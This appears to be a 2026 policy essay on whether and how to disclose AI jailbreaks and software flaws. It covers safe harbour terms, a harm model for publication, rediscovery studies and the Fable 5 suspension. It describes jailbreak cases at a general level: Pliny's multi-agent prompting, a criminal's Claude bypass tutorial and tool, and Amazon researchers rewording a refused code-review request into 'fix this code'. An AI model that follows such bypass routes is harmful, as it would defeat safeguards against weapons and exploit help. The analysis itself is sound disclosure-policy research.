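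In January 2026, HackerOne published standard safe harbour wording for companies to adopt. Its older safe harbour covers ordinary security research, while the new one explicitly covers "safety bypasses" and unintended outputs, which should include jailbreaks. According to HackerOne (2026), companies that adopt it promise not to take legal action against researchers, to exempt them from some restrictive terms, and to support them if someone else brings a claim over the authorised research.

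The wording also addresses the complaint about sole discretion. HackerOne says a company shouldn't decide by itself that someone acted in bad faith, and can't withdraw the protection retroactively. If the two sides disagree, they are supposed to consult common best practices, but nobody is assigned to settle the dispute. The promise covers only systems the company owns or controls, so a researcher testing an exploit like Comment and Control, which worked on agents from three companies, would need the same promise from all three.

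HackerOne switches on the older safe harbour by default for new programmes, but a company has to opt in to the AI version. Opting in doesn't change the programme's scope, so a company could promise not to sue jailbreakers and still refuse to accept or pay for their reports. HackerOne's announcement lists Anthropic among its customers but doesn't name any company that has adopted the AI version.

In August 2026, Barton-Cooper and Gleave wrote that safe-harbour promises may still not clearly cover jailbreaks, because many companies exclude jailbreaks from their security programmes. Anthropic's disclosure policy, as CyberScoop quotes it, protects people who test "for the sole purpose" of finding a reportable vulnerability and do no more than they need to prove it. A jailbreaker could meet both conditions and still not know whether Anthropic considers the jailbreak a reportable vulnerability.

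Ordinary software companies have made clearer commitments. GitHub promises not to pursue civil or criminal action, or notify the police, over good-faith or accidental violations of its bounty rules. It also won't pass details of a report to another affected company until that company agrees not to take legal action against the researcher.

### Nightmare Eclipse and Microsoft

A 2026 dispute over ordinary software shows how much alarm a company can cause by mentioning legal action, even if it never sues. Between 3 April and 17 May, a researcher using the name Nightmare Eclipse published working exploits for six Windows flaws without first giving Microsoft the details. Clubic's *Microsoft tente-t-il de faire taire un chercheur ?* reports that attackers used three of the flaws before a fix existed. The security company Huntress saw attacks using one of the exploits by 10 April.

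The researcher says that he tried to report the flaws through Microsoft's usual portal, but that the company revoked his access before he had published anything. In a post quoted by The Hacker News (2026), he accuses Microsoft of refusing to communicate with him and deleting the account he used to report bugs. He also seems to have received no bounties, according to *Microsoft's GitHub bans security researcher who posted zero-day Windows exploits* (Tom's Hardware). Microsoft told CPO Magazine that it doesn't remove researchers' accounts from the portal and that it couldn't confirm which account he meant.

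GitHub, which Microsoft owns, banned him on 23 May. He moved the code to GitLab, which blocked him three days later. On 27 May, Microsoft's security response team wrote in *A shared responsibility* (2026) that releasing exploit code for unpatched flaws in this way is "never justifiable". The team added that Microsoft's Digital Crimes Unit would continue bringing cases against attackers "and those that enable their criminal activity".

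The post didn't name the researcher, and Microsoft may have meant only criminals and their suppliers, but many security researchers read it as a threat against him. In HotHardware's *Microsoft Faces Backlash Over Criminal Probe Threat Against Security Researcher*, Moussouris calls the move "over the top" and predicts that researchers will stop trusting Microsoft. Kevin Beaumont, a former Microsoft employee, calls it "a new low", though he doesn't support the releases. On 1 June Microsoft said it had "no intention to pursue action" against researchers who publish their findings, according to The Record's *Microsoft says it will not pursue security researchers after zero-day backlash*.

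An article in Lawfare argues that such warnings delay defenders, because a researcher who stops to consult a lawyer reports the flaw later, while attackers keep looking for it. That delay is plausible, but Nightmare Eclipse wasn't deterred. TechRadar's *Microsoft's nemesis returns* counted his tenth disclosure in August. The next month he released exploits for products from three other companies (Arghire, 2026, *Nightmare Eclipse Drops CrowdStrike, Nvidia, Avast Zero-Day Exploits*). His complaints about Microsoft don't justify putting those companies' customers at risk. In November he published another Windows exploit (Arghire, 2026, *Nightmare Eclipse Drops Windows Zero-Day Exploit 'SignDrop'*).

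In September the researcher identified himself as Abdelhamid Naceri, a former member of the Microsoft team that handles vulnerability reports. By his account, reported in Хакер's *Nightmare Eclipse раскрыл свою личность и опубликовал новый 0-day-эксплоит* (2026), Microsoft gave him notice in March 2025, a few months before he expected permanent residence in Germany. He says he refused a financial settlement because he wanted to stay in the country, then lost his case in a Cologne labour court. He also admitted lying when he claimed Microsoft had sued him.

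The case is a weaker example of retaliation than Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggested a month earlier. All six exploits were public before Microsoft mentioned its Digital Crimes Unit, so that warning can't have provoked them, and the quarrel seems to have been at least partly about a lost job. Naceri's admission is also a reason to doubt his other accusations where he has no evidence. Still, Microsoft's wording worried researchers who had nothing to do with him, and the company could have avoided that by saying at the outset that it didn't mean them.

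### A redacted screenshot of a chemical recipe

Suppose a researcher uses an ordinary account to get a chatbot to give instructions for making a chemical weapon. They black out the instructions and post a screenshot on X to prove that the safeguards failed. The post doesn't include the prompt.

The greatest risk is to the researcher's account. The researcher broke the terms by asking for the instructions, so the redaction makes no difference. The company can also search its usage records for the conversation, as Anthropic did with Pliny's examples. The safe harbour that Longpre and colleagues propose might protect a researcher who had reported the jailbreak promptly, since the picture arguably reveals no details of the method. Anthropic's stricter disclosure policy probably wouldn't, because the post reveals that a flaw exists.

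The company would find it hard to win a lawsuit. The researcher used a chatbot that was open to them, and to sue under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the company would usually have to show a loss of at least $5,000. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act is a poor fit too, because the safeguard is meant to stop people making weapons, not to protect a copyrighted work. The company is more likely to send a threatening letter, which the researcher might have to pay a lawyer to answer.

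Criminal liability depends more on the country. American federal law forbids teaching people to make weapons of mass destruction if the teacher intends the information to be used in a violent crime or knows that the recipient plans to use it for one. A redacted screenshot doesn't teach anyone to make such a weapon. In Britain, section 58 of the Terrorism Act 2000 makes it a crime to collect or possess information likely to be useful to a terrorist without a reasonable excuse, such as academic research or journalism. A hobbyist would have a less certain defence.

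The British offence could apply to a researcher who saves the model's full answer on their computer, even if they never publish anything. Redaction protects the public, but the researcher still has to decide whether to keep the original. Deleting it reduces the legal risk of possession but destroys the best evidence that the jailbreak worked.

In many countries, possessing sexual images of children is a crime whatever the purpose, even if the images were made by AI. Longpre and colleagues surveyed twelve reporting systems for FLARE-AI, and only one, the AI Incident Database, gave any guidance on such images. A company can't waive criminal law, so researchers who test whether AI systems produce these images need governments to protect them.

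Barton-Cooper's report to xAI is the closest real case, although he sent his redacted screenshots to the company instead of posting them. He mentions no ban or legal threat, and he did roughly what the proposed safe harbour would require.

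## Does publication do more harm than good?

Barton-Cooper kept his chemical weapons jailbreak private for ten months and saw no sign that xAI acted on it. Nightmare Eclipse published Windows exploits without first sending Microsoft the details, and attackers were using one of them within a week of the first release. Two cases can't show what other researchers should do, because whether publication does more harm than secrecy depends on facts about the flaw. Much of the argument over disclosure is a disagreement about those facts.

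### The premises on each side

The case for early publication rests on five premises:

- Attackers will find the flaw anyway, or already have.
- The vendor can fix it.
- Publicity makes the vendor fix it sooner.
- Few additional attackers will use the flaw once it is public.
- Users and policymakers can do something useful with the knowledge.

Someone who favours secrecy doesn't have to reject all five. The other benefits may not outweigh the harm if publication brings in enough new attackers, and publicity can't speed up a fix if nobody can fix the flaw.

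*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) examined most of these premises after a dispute about GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in stages because it feared misuse. Critics of the staged release borrowed their arguments from software security. Two master's students at Brown University rebuilt the model and published it, partly to show that holding it back was futile.

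Shevlane and Dafoe argue that software is unusually well suited to publishing vulnerabilities. A vendor can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and users receive it over the internet. Locks are less well suited. In 2003 a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to replace the locks with a different system.

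They also reject one version of the first premise, that a researcher may as well publish because another researcher soon will. Anyone in the field could use that excuse, so they suggest asking what rule the whole field should follow. This is a good answer to academics racing each other, but not to criminals, who won't follow the field's rule.

"The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge" tentatively concludes that publishing AI research makes misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases. One example is a fraud in which criminals imitated a chief executive's voice on the telephone. Nobody can patch people's habit of recognising each other by voice. Jailbreaks are easier to deal with, because the company that hosts the model can change it for everyone at once, but they are usually harder to fix than ordinary bugs. The paper's conclusion therefore doesn't carry over to jailbreaks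 without further evidence.

### A simple model of the harm

The premises can be combined in one calculation:

expected harm = attackers who know × harm per attacker per day × days until the fix

Publishing a vulnerability increases the number of attackers and may reduce the number of days until it is fixed. If each attacker does the same harm per day, publication reduces total harm only when it shortens the wait by a larger factor than it multiplies the attackers. With ten times as many attackers, the fix has to arrive in less than a tenth of the time.

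The numbers in the table are illustrative. Two attackers know about the flaw at the start, and publication immediately raises that to 20. Each attacker does one unit of harm a day. In the rediscovery column, if the flaw stays secret, one more attacker finds it every five days until all 20 know about it on day 90.

| Flaw | Secret, no rediscovery | Secret, with rediscovery | Published at once |
|---|---|---|---|
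| Fixed in 7 days if secret, 3 if published | 14 | 19 | 60 |
| Fixed in 90 days if secret, 14 if published | 180 | 990 | 280 |
| Never fully fixed (harm over one year) | 730 | 6,490 | 7,300 |

Secrecy is better than publication for the flaw that takes a week to fix. Even allowing for the chance that someone else finds the flaw independently, publication would be better only if it led to a fix in less than a day.

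The answer reverses for the flaw that takes three months to fix. If attackers would not rediscover the flaw on their own, publication does less harm only if it brings the fix within nine days. Rediscovery extends that limit to about seven weeks, because many attackers would have found the flaw by then anyway.

For the flaw that nobody can fully fix, secrecy prevents 90% of the harm if no one else finds it, but only 11% if others do. In the second case, publication does less harm than secrecy if it helps defenders reduce the harm each attacker does by a little more than 11%, for example by limiting what a hijacked agent can reach.

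Researchers can also report privately and set a deadline for publication. Suppose a vendor would take 90 days to fix a flaw if left alone, and a researcher gives it 30. With rediscovery, the harm falls from 990 to 150 if the vendor meets the deadline. If the vendor still takes 90 days, the harm rises to 1,350, because publication gives all 20 attackers the flaw for the last 60 days. So the deadline is worth setting if the vendor has more than a 30% chance of meeting it. Without rediscovery, the chance would have to be above 90%.

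Severity doesn't change which option wins in any of these comparisons, because a flaw that does ten times as much harm per attacker multiplies every number in the table by ten. Shevlane and Dafoe likewise say that greater potential harm amplifies the consequences of disclosure, whether good or bad. Severity does matter when a single successful attack would be catastrophic, because the average then hides the case people most want to avoid.

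### Would attackers find it anyway?

The best recent evidence on rediscovery concerns ordinary software flaws that people found with AI. In a spring 2026 thread on the oss-security mailing list, Jeremy Stanley questioned whether embargoes still made sense. In the same thread, Clemens Lang, who works on cryptography at Red Hat, said that several independent groups using language models were reporting the same flaw during its embargo.

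Greg Dahlman thought it mattered how the finder had discovered the flaw. If a small free model on a desktop computer could find it, many attackers could too, but few could if the search had cost Anthropic tens of thousands of dollars. He also warned that language models speed up finding flaws more than fixing them, and that dropping embargoes would interrupt maintainers without giving them more time to write patches.

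Jacob Bachmeyer answered a related objection by pointing out that the work of maintaining an embargo can itself delay the patch. He suggested treating duplicate reports as a sign that a flaw is already partly public. An account promoting an AI product replied that it had reported about a dozen flaws to one project without hearing of any duplicates. Bachmeyer noted that many maintainers have stopped answering AI-generated reports, so their silence isn't good evidence that a report was unique.

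Experiments give some support to Dahlman's distinction. *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (2026) tested whether three models could find six bugs linked to Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model used to look for software flaws. Each model had three attempts at each bug. GPT-5.5 found the right bug in 5 of 18 attempts, Claude Opus 4.7 in one and Kimi K2 in none. GPT-5.5's attempts cost about $61 in total, or roughly $12 per success.

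A larger benchmark, *HoF-Bench* (2026), tested models on flaws that an AI system had already found in real software. Most of these flaws could be found again, but no single run found more than half. Repeating the scan helped, and dividing the same number of scans among different models helped more, because the models missed different flaws. This matters for an embargo because attackers use different models and repeat their scans, so together they could find more of the undisclosed flaws than any single run would.

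*HoF-Bench* gave the models the files that contained the flaws, which made the task easier than searching a whole program. But a real attacker doesn't need to find one particular flaw. The experiments show that AI makes rediscovery easy in some cases, but they can't show how often an attacker finds a flaw during its embargo.

### Anthropic's shorter deadline

Anthropic reports large numbers of flaws that Claude finds in other people's software. In November 2026, according to ITPro, the company said it was seeing "a higher rate of vulnerability rediscovery" and that people could no longer expect a reported flaw to stay private for months. The passages ITPro quotes don't include a figure for the rate.

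The new deadlines, 30 days for serious flaws and 45 for others, replace a single 90-day deadline. Help Net Security's *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* also reports that Anthropic will aim to bring in an outside coordinator after 15 days instead of 30 if a maintainer doesn't answer, and that it will release full technical details 30 days after a patch comes out instead of 45.

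Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* allows exceptions. Maintainers who are making progress can ask for 14 more days. For a flaw that attackers are already using, Anthropic aims to publish after seven days, with a possible extension of another seven.

Project Zero will move to the same 30-day deadline a year later, but for every flaw. According to Infosecurity Magazine, it argues that a flaw's severity doesn't affect how likely attackers are to find it. The model supports Project Zero on this point, though Anthropic's approach makes sense if maintainers can't fix everything in a month and have to choose what to fix first.

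Whether maintainers can meet the new deadline is much less clear. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic had disclosed 5,087 vulnerabilities to 680 open-source projects and knew of patches for 629 of the vulnerabilities, or 12%. These figures show a large backlog, but 12% isn't the share that would meet a 30-day deadline, because some of the reports were probably recent and Anthropic may not have heard about every patch.

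A deadline speeds up a fix only if the vendor believes that publication will follow, and Anthropic hasn't always enforced its existing deadline. According to Help Net Security, Anthropic was still holding serious reports unpublished after more than 90 days, and gave those maintainers another 30 days.

The policy covers ordinary software flaws, so none of this is direct evidence about jailbreaks. But if a software flaw can't be expected to stay secret for 90 days, Anthropic needs some other reason to keep biological jailbreaks secret indefinitely, such as the danger of the model's answers.

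No study has measured how often two people independently find the same jailbreak. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report a large number of universal jailbreaks, so keeping one secret may do little good even if nobody else finds it, because attackers can use another. Fixing the reported jailbreak would then do little good either.

### Can companies fix jailbreaks?

A company can block the exact prompt a researcher reports while the method behind it still works, or block the method while the model remains vulnerable to new ones. People who disagree about whether jailbreaks can be fixed often differ on whether "fixed" means blocking one prompt, blocking a method, or preventing new methods from working.

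Barton-Cooper and Gleave think companies can usually fix a reported jailbreak, and they dispute Google's claim that these problems need "long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Google may still be right about the model as a whole, since blocking one class of jailbreaks doesn't block the others.

The best older measurement comes from Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do Anything Now*. They collected 15,140 prompts shared on Reddit, Discord, prompt websites and in public datasets between December 2022 and December 2023, and identified 1,405 as jailbreaks. They then tested jailbreaks on six models with questions from 13 forbidden subjects. Five of the jailbreaks got answers about 95% of the time from the models then behind ChatGPT.

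After OpenAI released a new version of ChatGPT in November 2023, about 71% of the prompts succeeded less than a tenth of the time. Shen and colleagues inferred that OpenAI had added a safeguard without announcing it. When they then changed 1% of the words in the most effective prompts, the success rate rose from 47.7% to 51.7%. Changing 5% raised it to 77.8%, and changing 10% raised it to 85.7%.

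So OpenAI had made most of the public prompts less effective, but an attacker could lightly edit the best ones to restore much of their lost effectiveness. This partial fix stops people who copy a prompt unchanged and slows the rest down by a few minutes. The models are now old, and the safety classifiers on newer systems don't all work the same way, so the exact percentages are weak evidence about models released in 2026.

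*Dark LLMs* (Fire, Elbazis and colleagues, 2025) started from a jailbreak that someone had posted on Reddit more than seven months earlier and that still worked on many leading models. The researchers developed it into a universal jailbreak that worked on nearly all the models they tested. When they reported it, several companies didn't reply, and others said that jailbreaks were outside the scope of their bug bounty programs.

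These results don't show how long a typical jailbreak lasts. Shen and colleagues found that the oldest of their five best prompts had been online for more than 240 days, but a prompt can stay online after it stops working. Fire and colleagues started from a jailbreak that had survived, not from a random sample of old ones. The old DeepSeek jailbreak that still worked in May 2026 has the same problem.

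*JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) offers a rough way to track many prompts at once. The website JailbreakChat, which ran from 2023 to 2024, let users vote for prompts that worked and against those that didn't. Users could change their votes later, so a falling score might mean that a company had blocked the prompt. But the site put the most popular prompts at the top, where more people saw them, so votes also reflected popularity and can't replace weekly tests of the same prompts on the same models.

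Even completely fixing every reported flaw might not make the product much safer. In *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea?* (2005), Eric Rescorla used records of published software vulnerabilities to test whether finding and fixing flaws left fewer in a program. He found no clear evidence that it did. If it doesn't, each disclosure tells attackers about a new flaw while barely reducing the number left for them to find.

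Rescorla's argument may fit jailbreaks better than ordinary software. Language models accept any text, so nobody can list every way of asking for something, as Zou's program showed. The argument is weaker where a report leads to a general defence, because a company that learns to block a whole class of jailbreaks has reduced the supply of jailbreaks, even if the researcher submitted only one example.

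On this premise alone, publicity is more useful for a sandbox hole than for a jailbreak or a prompt injection, because the vendor can usually fix a sandbox hole permanently. It is least useful for flaws in models that people have already downloaded.

### Does publicity speed up the fix?

In ordinary software, there is fairly good evidence that disclosure leads vendors to release patches sooner. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (2010), by Ashish Arora and colleagues, used data from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus and found that disclosure made a vendor nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. Vendors may also have been quicker for reasons the data didn't record, but the effect is large.

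If that ratio applied to the three-month flaw in the model, publication would cut the average wait from 90 days to 36. With ten times as many attackers, the harm would be 720. Secrecy would cause a quarter of that harm if nobody else found the flaw, but 990 if others did. The speed-up that Arora and colleagues measured would therefore justify immediate publication only where rediscovery was common.

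The threat of publication can achieve much of the same effect without giving attackers the details. Between February 2015, when Google Project Zero began offering 14-day extensions to its 90-day deadline, and July 2025, vendors fixed 1,629 of 1,927 flaws within the 90 days. They fixed another 238 during the extension, about four out of five of those that had missed the deadline. Project Zero published the remaining 60 without a patch.

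That looks like vendors working towards a deadline, although Project Zero grants the extension only when the vendor expects to finish in time. Project Zero also says that one vendor doubled the frequency of its security updates in response to the policy.

Longer deadlines seem to produce longer waits, perhaps because vendors use the time they get. The Zero Day Initiative normally gives vendors 120 days, and *SoK* (2026), a survey of language models in vulnerability research, examined 1,417 of its advisories. In every year from 2016 to 2026, the median time from report to release for fixed flaws was between 96 and 119 days, even though AI tools that help write patches improved a great deal over that period.

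Google's median time to fix Chrome bugs reported by outsiders fell from 50 days in 2020–2023 to between 36 and 45 days in 2026. Reports that named an AI system as the finder took 16 to 26 days, perhaps because they were clearer or concerned simpler bugs. Even a well-funded team therefore took more than 30 days to fix a typical outside report, which is a reason to doubt that smaller projects can meet Anthropic's new deadline.

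The evidence on jailbreaks is mostly anecdotal. Mindgard heard from Moonshot after the BBC asked for comment, but a reply doesn't show that the company fixed the problem. The Reddit jailbreak that Fire and colleagues used had been public for seven months and still worked, though a post in a jailbreaking forum puts little pressure on a company and a headline might put on more. Nobody has compared how quickly companies fix jailbreaks that appear in the news with how quickly they fix those that researchers report quietly.

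### How many more attackers use it?

*Before We Knew It* (2012), by Leyla Bilge and Tudor Dumitraș of the security company Symantec, provides the strongest evidence from software for keeping flaws secret. They searched records from 11 million computers for attacks that began before anyone disclosed the flaw, and found 18 flaws that had been exploited this way. After disclosure, the volume of attacks rose by as much as 100,000 times.

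No realistic speed-up could make publication worthwhile if it multiplied harm by anything close to 100,000, but that figure is the largest increase, not the average, and it counts attacks, not attackers. Attacks on ordinary software also continue after the patch because many people don't install it, whereas a fix to a model that a company hosts reaches every user at once.

The same study also offers evidence in favor of publication. On average, attackers had been using the flaws for 312 days before disclosure, and during that time secrecy protected them from discovery and left their victims unaware. However, the study covered only flaws that attackers had already found, so it can't show how often attackers find flaws before they are disclosed.

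Google Project Zero says it has seen no substantial difference in how often attackers reuse flaws it published before a patch and flaws it published after one. It explains that attackers prefer flaws that need little extra work, or complete exploits that have leaked, and that its reports seldom provide either.

A jailbreak prompt takes little extra work to exploit, because anyone who can paste text into a chatbot can use it, at least until the company blocks that wording. Project Zero's reassuring experience therefore applies reasonably well to a general description of a jailbreak, but hardly at all to the full prompt.

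Events in 2026 show how fast attackers can act on a complete exploit. A security team published "Copy Fail", a flaw in the Linux operating system, with a 732-byte script to exploit it. Within days, Iranian attackers were using the flaw to take over servers, according to The Decoder. When the five-day Linux embargo collapsed soon afterwards, no distribution had a patch ready, and Microsoft confirmed attacks within 24 hours.

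Shevlane and Dafoe predict that publication most helps attackers who can use the knowledge but could not have discovered it. Skilled attackers can find a flaw themselves, and the least skilled can't use a research paper. A ready-made tool also helps less skilled attackers. By this reasoning, publishing a full jailbreak prompt helps almost anyone who can write a message, while describing a method mainly helps people who could rebuild the prompt.

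The model's assumption that each attacker does the same harm is least reliable for weapons. In ordinary hacking, twenty unskilled attackers may do less damage than one expert. But safeguards against biological weapons exist largely to stop people who lack the knowledge to make one, and those people are the most likely to benefit from a prompt they can copy. The assumption could therefore understate the harm they would do or, because most of them would be unable to carry out the instructions, overstate it.

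### Who uses public jailbreaks

Many people read and share jailbreaks. Shen and colleagues found 803 accounts that had posted at least one, and 28 that had kept refining theirs for more than 100 days. The Reddit forum for ChatGPT jailbreaks had about 13,500 members when they collected their data, and Fire and colleagues reported that it had about 141,000 by May 2025. Most of these people are presumably not criminals. In Shen and colleagues' tests, models answered forbidden questions about political lobbying most often, and those answers would help an attacker less than instructions for making a weapon.

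Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains members in jailbreaking so that they can repair weapons, design explosives and plan attacks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave don't say whether the group gets its methods from researchers, criminals or its own experiments, though the answer would matter a great deal for disclosure.

Cato CTRL, the research unit of the security company Cato Networks, reported on a criminal calling himself Trim. On 31 March 2026, he posted a tutorial on a Russian-language forum with six ways around the safeguards of Anthropic's Claude Opus. On 21 June he returned with a tool that looks for weaknesses in websites and writes a report on how to exploit them, according to Infosecurity Magazine. He offered free access to the first 50 testers and named partners who would help him make money from it.

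The tool combined a jailbroken Claude with the Chinese model GLM-5 and 14 ordinary scanning programs. Trim said he had paid $4 for unauthorised access to Claude. He also advised readers to switch to other companies' models when Claude refused, so a perfect fix by Anthropic would not have ended the business.

Trim went from tutorial to paid product in 82 days. This shows how quickly a criminal can turn jailbreaks into a service, but it shows little about the effects of publication by researchers. Trim wasn't a security researcher, and he built the tool from six techniques he already knew. He might have known all six even if nobody had ever published a jailbreak in good faith. The case would be evidence about the effect of publication if buyers or rivals had copied the tutorial, but the press account mentions only one forum member who replied to confirm the methods.

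Trim's tutorial weakens the case for secrecy in one way, because it shows that attackers share what they know. Even if a researcher keeps a jailbreak private, a criminal who finds it may pass it on to many others. In the model, the number of attackers would then rise in jumps instead of by one every five days. The tool's quality is uncertain, because Cato sells network security and the claims about the tool came from Trim's own advertising.

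### What users and policymakers gain

Users gain most from publication when they can protect themselves. The Dispatch researchers told people which setting to turn off, and OX told developers which connections to block. In the model, such steps reduce the harm per attacker even before the vendor fixes anything. If half the users of the three-month flaw turned off the affected feature on the first day, the harm from publication would fall from 280 to 140, which is less than the harm from secrecy even if nobody rediscovered the flaw.

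Users can do much less about a jailbreak, because the person using it is the attacker and the victims may never have used the model. A business that builds on the model could add its own filter, but someone at risk from a weapon or a fraud has no setting to change. Early publication of a jailbreak therefore has to be justified mainly by what companies and governments will do in response.

Policymakers mostly need to know that a safeguard failed, how dangerous the answers were, whether the company heard about it, and how long the fix took. They can learn this without seeing the prompt that broke the safeguard. Barton-Cooper and Gleave complain that strict NDAs hide the extent of the risk and the speed of companies' responses from officials and the public. Releasing the prompt would add little to that information unless officials had no trusted expert to test it.

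Google Project Zero makes a similar distinction, saying that merely announcing a flaw in a complex program doesn't help attackers, who already assume that such programs have flaws. This applies even more clearly to chatbots, since everyone in the field knows that people can jailbreak them. An announcement does help attackers when it describes the idea fully enough for readers to rebuild the prompt, as with the poetry method.

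Another announcement or screenshot showing that a model can be jailbroken may not teach officials much, because, as Shevlane and Dafoe point out, an alarm is redundant if defenders already know about the danger. A specific account is more useful. For example, regulators learn something about xAI from Barton-Cooper's report that the company sent only an automatic reply.

Other defenders can use the full details of a jailbreak to test whether a fix works and to check whether their own models have the same weakness. But researchers can share these details privately, and the defenders who need them most, such as other companies whose models the jailbreak affects, are usually easy to identify. Publishing the full prompt also gives it to everyone else. Publication is easier to defend after a fix, when outsiders need the prompt to check the company's claim, than on the day of discovery.

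### What no study has measured

No study has measured how much more harm attackers do with a jailbreak after someone publishes it. The software studies measure attacks on programs that people install, and Shen and colleagues measured whether prompts worked, not who used them for what. No one has measured how publicity changes the time companies take to fix jailbreaks, or how many attackers independently find a jailbreak during an embargo.

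For a flaw that takes three months to fix, changing only the assumption about rediscovery reversed the model's result on whether publication does more harm than good. Anyone who claims that publication is always right or always wrong is therefore relying on a guess. Asking researchers about their own cases wouldn't remove the guesswork, because they rarely see who copies their work.

AI companies are better placed to measure whether publishing a jailbreak increases its use. Anthropic searched its usage records after Pliny posted his examples from Fable 5, and companies could use similar searches to count the accounts that tried a jailbreak in the weeks before and after its publication. These searches would miss attackers who changed the wording and anyone running a downloaded model. Outside auditors would also need to check the counts, since a company that wants researchers to stay quiet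 has a reason to report a large increase.

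## How serious is a jailbreak? The Fable 5 suspension and the rating scales

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Within three days, Anthropic faced two separate claims that someone had got past the model's safeguards. Pliny the Liberator made the first publicly, and Fable 5 stayed online. Amazon researchers made the second in a private report that reached the US government, and Anthropic had to shut the model off for nearly three weeks. Companies and governments had no agreed way to rate how serious either jailbreak was.

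Commentators have sometimes treated the two claims as one. *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026), a post on the cryptographer Bruce Schneier's blog, Schneier on Security, says only that the restriction on cyberattacks "was bypassed within days". Anthropic accepts, in a limited sense, that Amazon's finding involved a bypass, but denies that Pliny's did.

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on the same day. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), both use the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of trusted partners for defensive security work. Anthropic says Mythos 5 can find and exploit software flaws more effectively than any other model. Fable 5's safeguards keep that ability from the public, so a jailbreak that removed them completely would be very serious.

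### Pliny's claim and Anthropic's denial

On 10 June, Pliny announced on X that he had "liberated" Fable 5. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, he said he had used a prompting method involving several AI agents to get useful information about cybersecurity, chemistry, explosives and psychological manipulation. He posted screenshots and what he said was Fable 5's system prompt, the standing instructions a company gives its model.

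The system prompt adds little to his claim, because Anthropic publishes its system prompts and doesn't consider it a security risk when a user gets Claude to reveal one.

Anthropic disputed the origin and usefulness of Pliny's examples, and it also objected to the word "jailbreak". Fable 5's two main kinds of defence are its training to refuse dangerous requests and separate classifiers that check the conversation whether or not the model refuses. Anthropic said Pliny had only got the model to continue after a refusal, which it said is possible with nearly every language model and doesn't switch off the classifiers. It also said a true jailbreak would have to give meaningful help with something like a biological weapon or a sophisticated cyberattack.

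Anthropic is right that a user who gets the model to answer instead of refusing still has to get past the classifiers. But the classifiers evidently let some of Fable 5's answers to Pliny through, either because the answers were harmless or because the classifiers failed to detect that they were harmful.

When a classifier blocks a request to Fable 5, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. Anthropic says some of Pliny's examples didn't come from Fable 5, and he may have mistaken Opus 4.8's answers for Fable 5's. That is a guess, but if it is right, the classifiers worked in those cases.

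Anthropic counts a bypass as a jailbreak only if it gives meaningful help, which makes severity part of the definition. Daily Security Review's *Anthropic Disputes Jailbreak Claim Against Claude Fable 5* says that vendors typically reserve the word for a complete and reliable bypass of every filter, while researchers often apply it to any method that produces restricted output, even inconsistently. A company using the vendors' definition can therefore say that nobody has jailbroken its model while people are getting answers it meant to withhold, and a method that researchers call a jailbreak may be useless to an attacker.

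By 30 June, Anthropic was calling the jailbreaks of Fable 5 reported so far "minor", without saying whether it now counted Pliny's among them. Calling a jailbreak minor is clearer than denying that it happened, because readers can then judge separately whether a safeguard failed and how much the failure matters.

### Amazon's report and the export controls

Amazon's researchers were not independent in the usual sense, and they did not publish their findings. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic, sells access to Anthropic's models through its cloud service, and is a partner in Project Glasswing, the programme through which Anthropic shares Mythos 5. The episode therefore isn't evidence of what happens when an outsider publishes a jailbreak. Pliny later withheld a jailbreak for fear of "more model bans", but the Fable 5 suspension had followed a private report.

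Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reconstructs the events, mostly from unnamed sources. Amazon called administration officials on the evening of Thursday 11 June to share its report. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning. Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. At 1 p.m., according to a source at Anthropic, the government gave the company 90 minutes to take down both Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because of a "national security threat" that it didn't explain.

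The formal order arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. The order used export control powers to bar every foreign national from both models, including those in the United States and on Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled the models for everyone. Users had lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 p.m.

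An export control was an odd tool for this problem. It would have let an American criminal keep using a model that officials considered a threat, while locking out a British hospital's security team. It led to the model's withdrawal for everyone only because Anthropic couldn't tell foreign users from American ones.

On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as saying officials had worked with the company "to analyze and approve Fable 5". No law required such approval when Anthropic launched the model. According to a source close to the company, Anthropic had told the government about the launch several times beforehand and nobody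 had objected.

One person familiar with the matter told Axios that the result was "a de-facto licensing regime". An administration official said that other companies' models were below the bar set by Mythos, but that any future model at or above it would need to go through the administration. So a jailbreak report can now affect whether a company may sell its product, which gives the company a much stronger reason to dispute how serious the jailbreak is.

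### What the Amazon researchers did

Amazon has not published its report, and most of what outsiders know about it comes from Anthropic and from Katie Moussouris, a bug bounty specialist to whom Anthropic gave a copy. Moussouris co-wrote the international standards on vulnerability disclosure, and she says Anthropic is not paying her (The Atlantic, quoted in Simon Willison's Weblog, 2026). But Anthropic chose her as a reader, and she wrote in June that she seemed to be the only outside expert who had seen the report.

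Moussouris describes the experiment in *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, a post on the website of her company, Luta Security. The researchers took open-source code with known flaws and added new code in which they had planted flaws. They asked Fable 5, Mythos and Opus to "review the code for security issues", and Fable 5 refused. They then asked the models to "fix this code", and Fable 5 complied. In several further manual steps, the researchers turned the output into scripts that test whether the repairs work.

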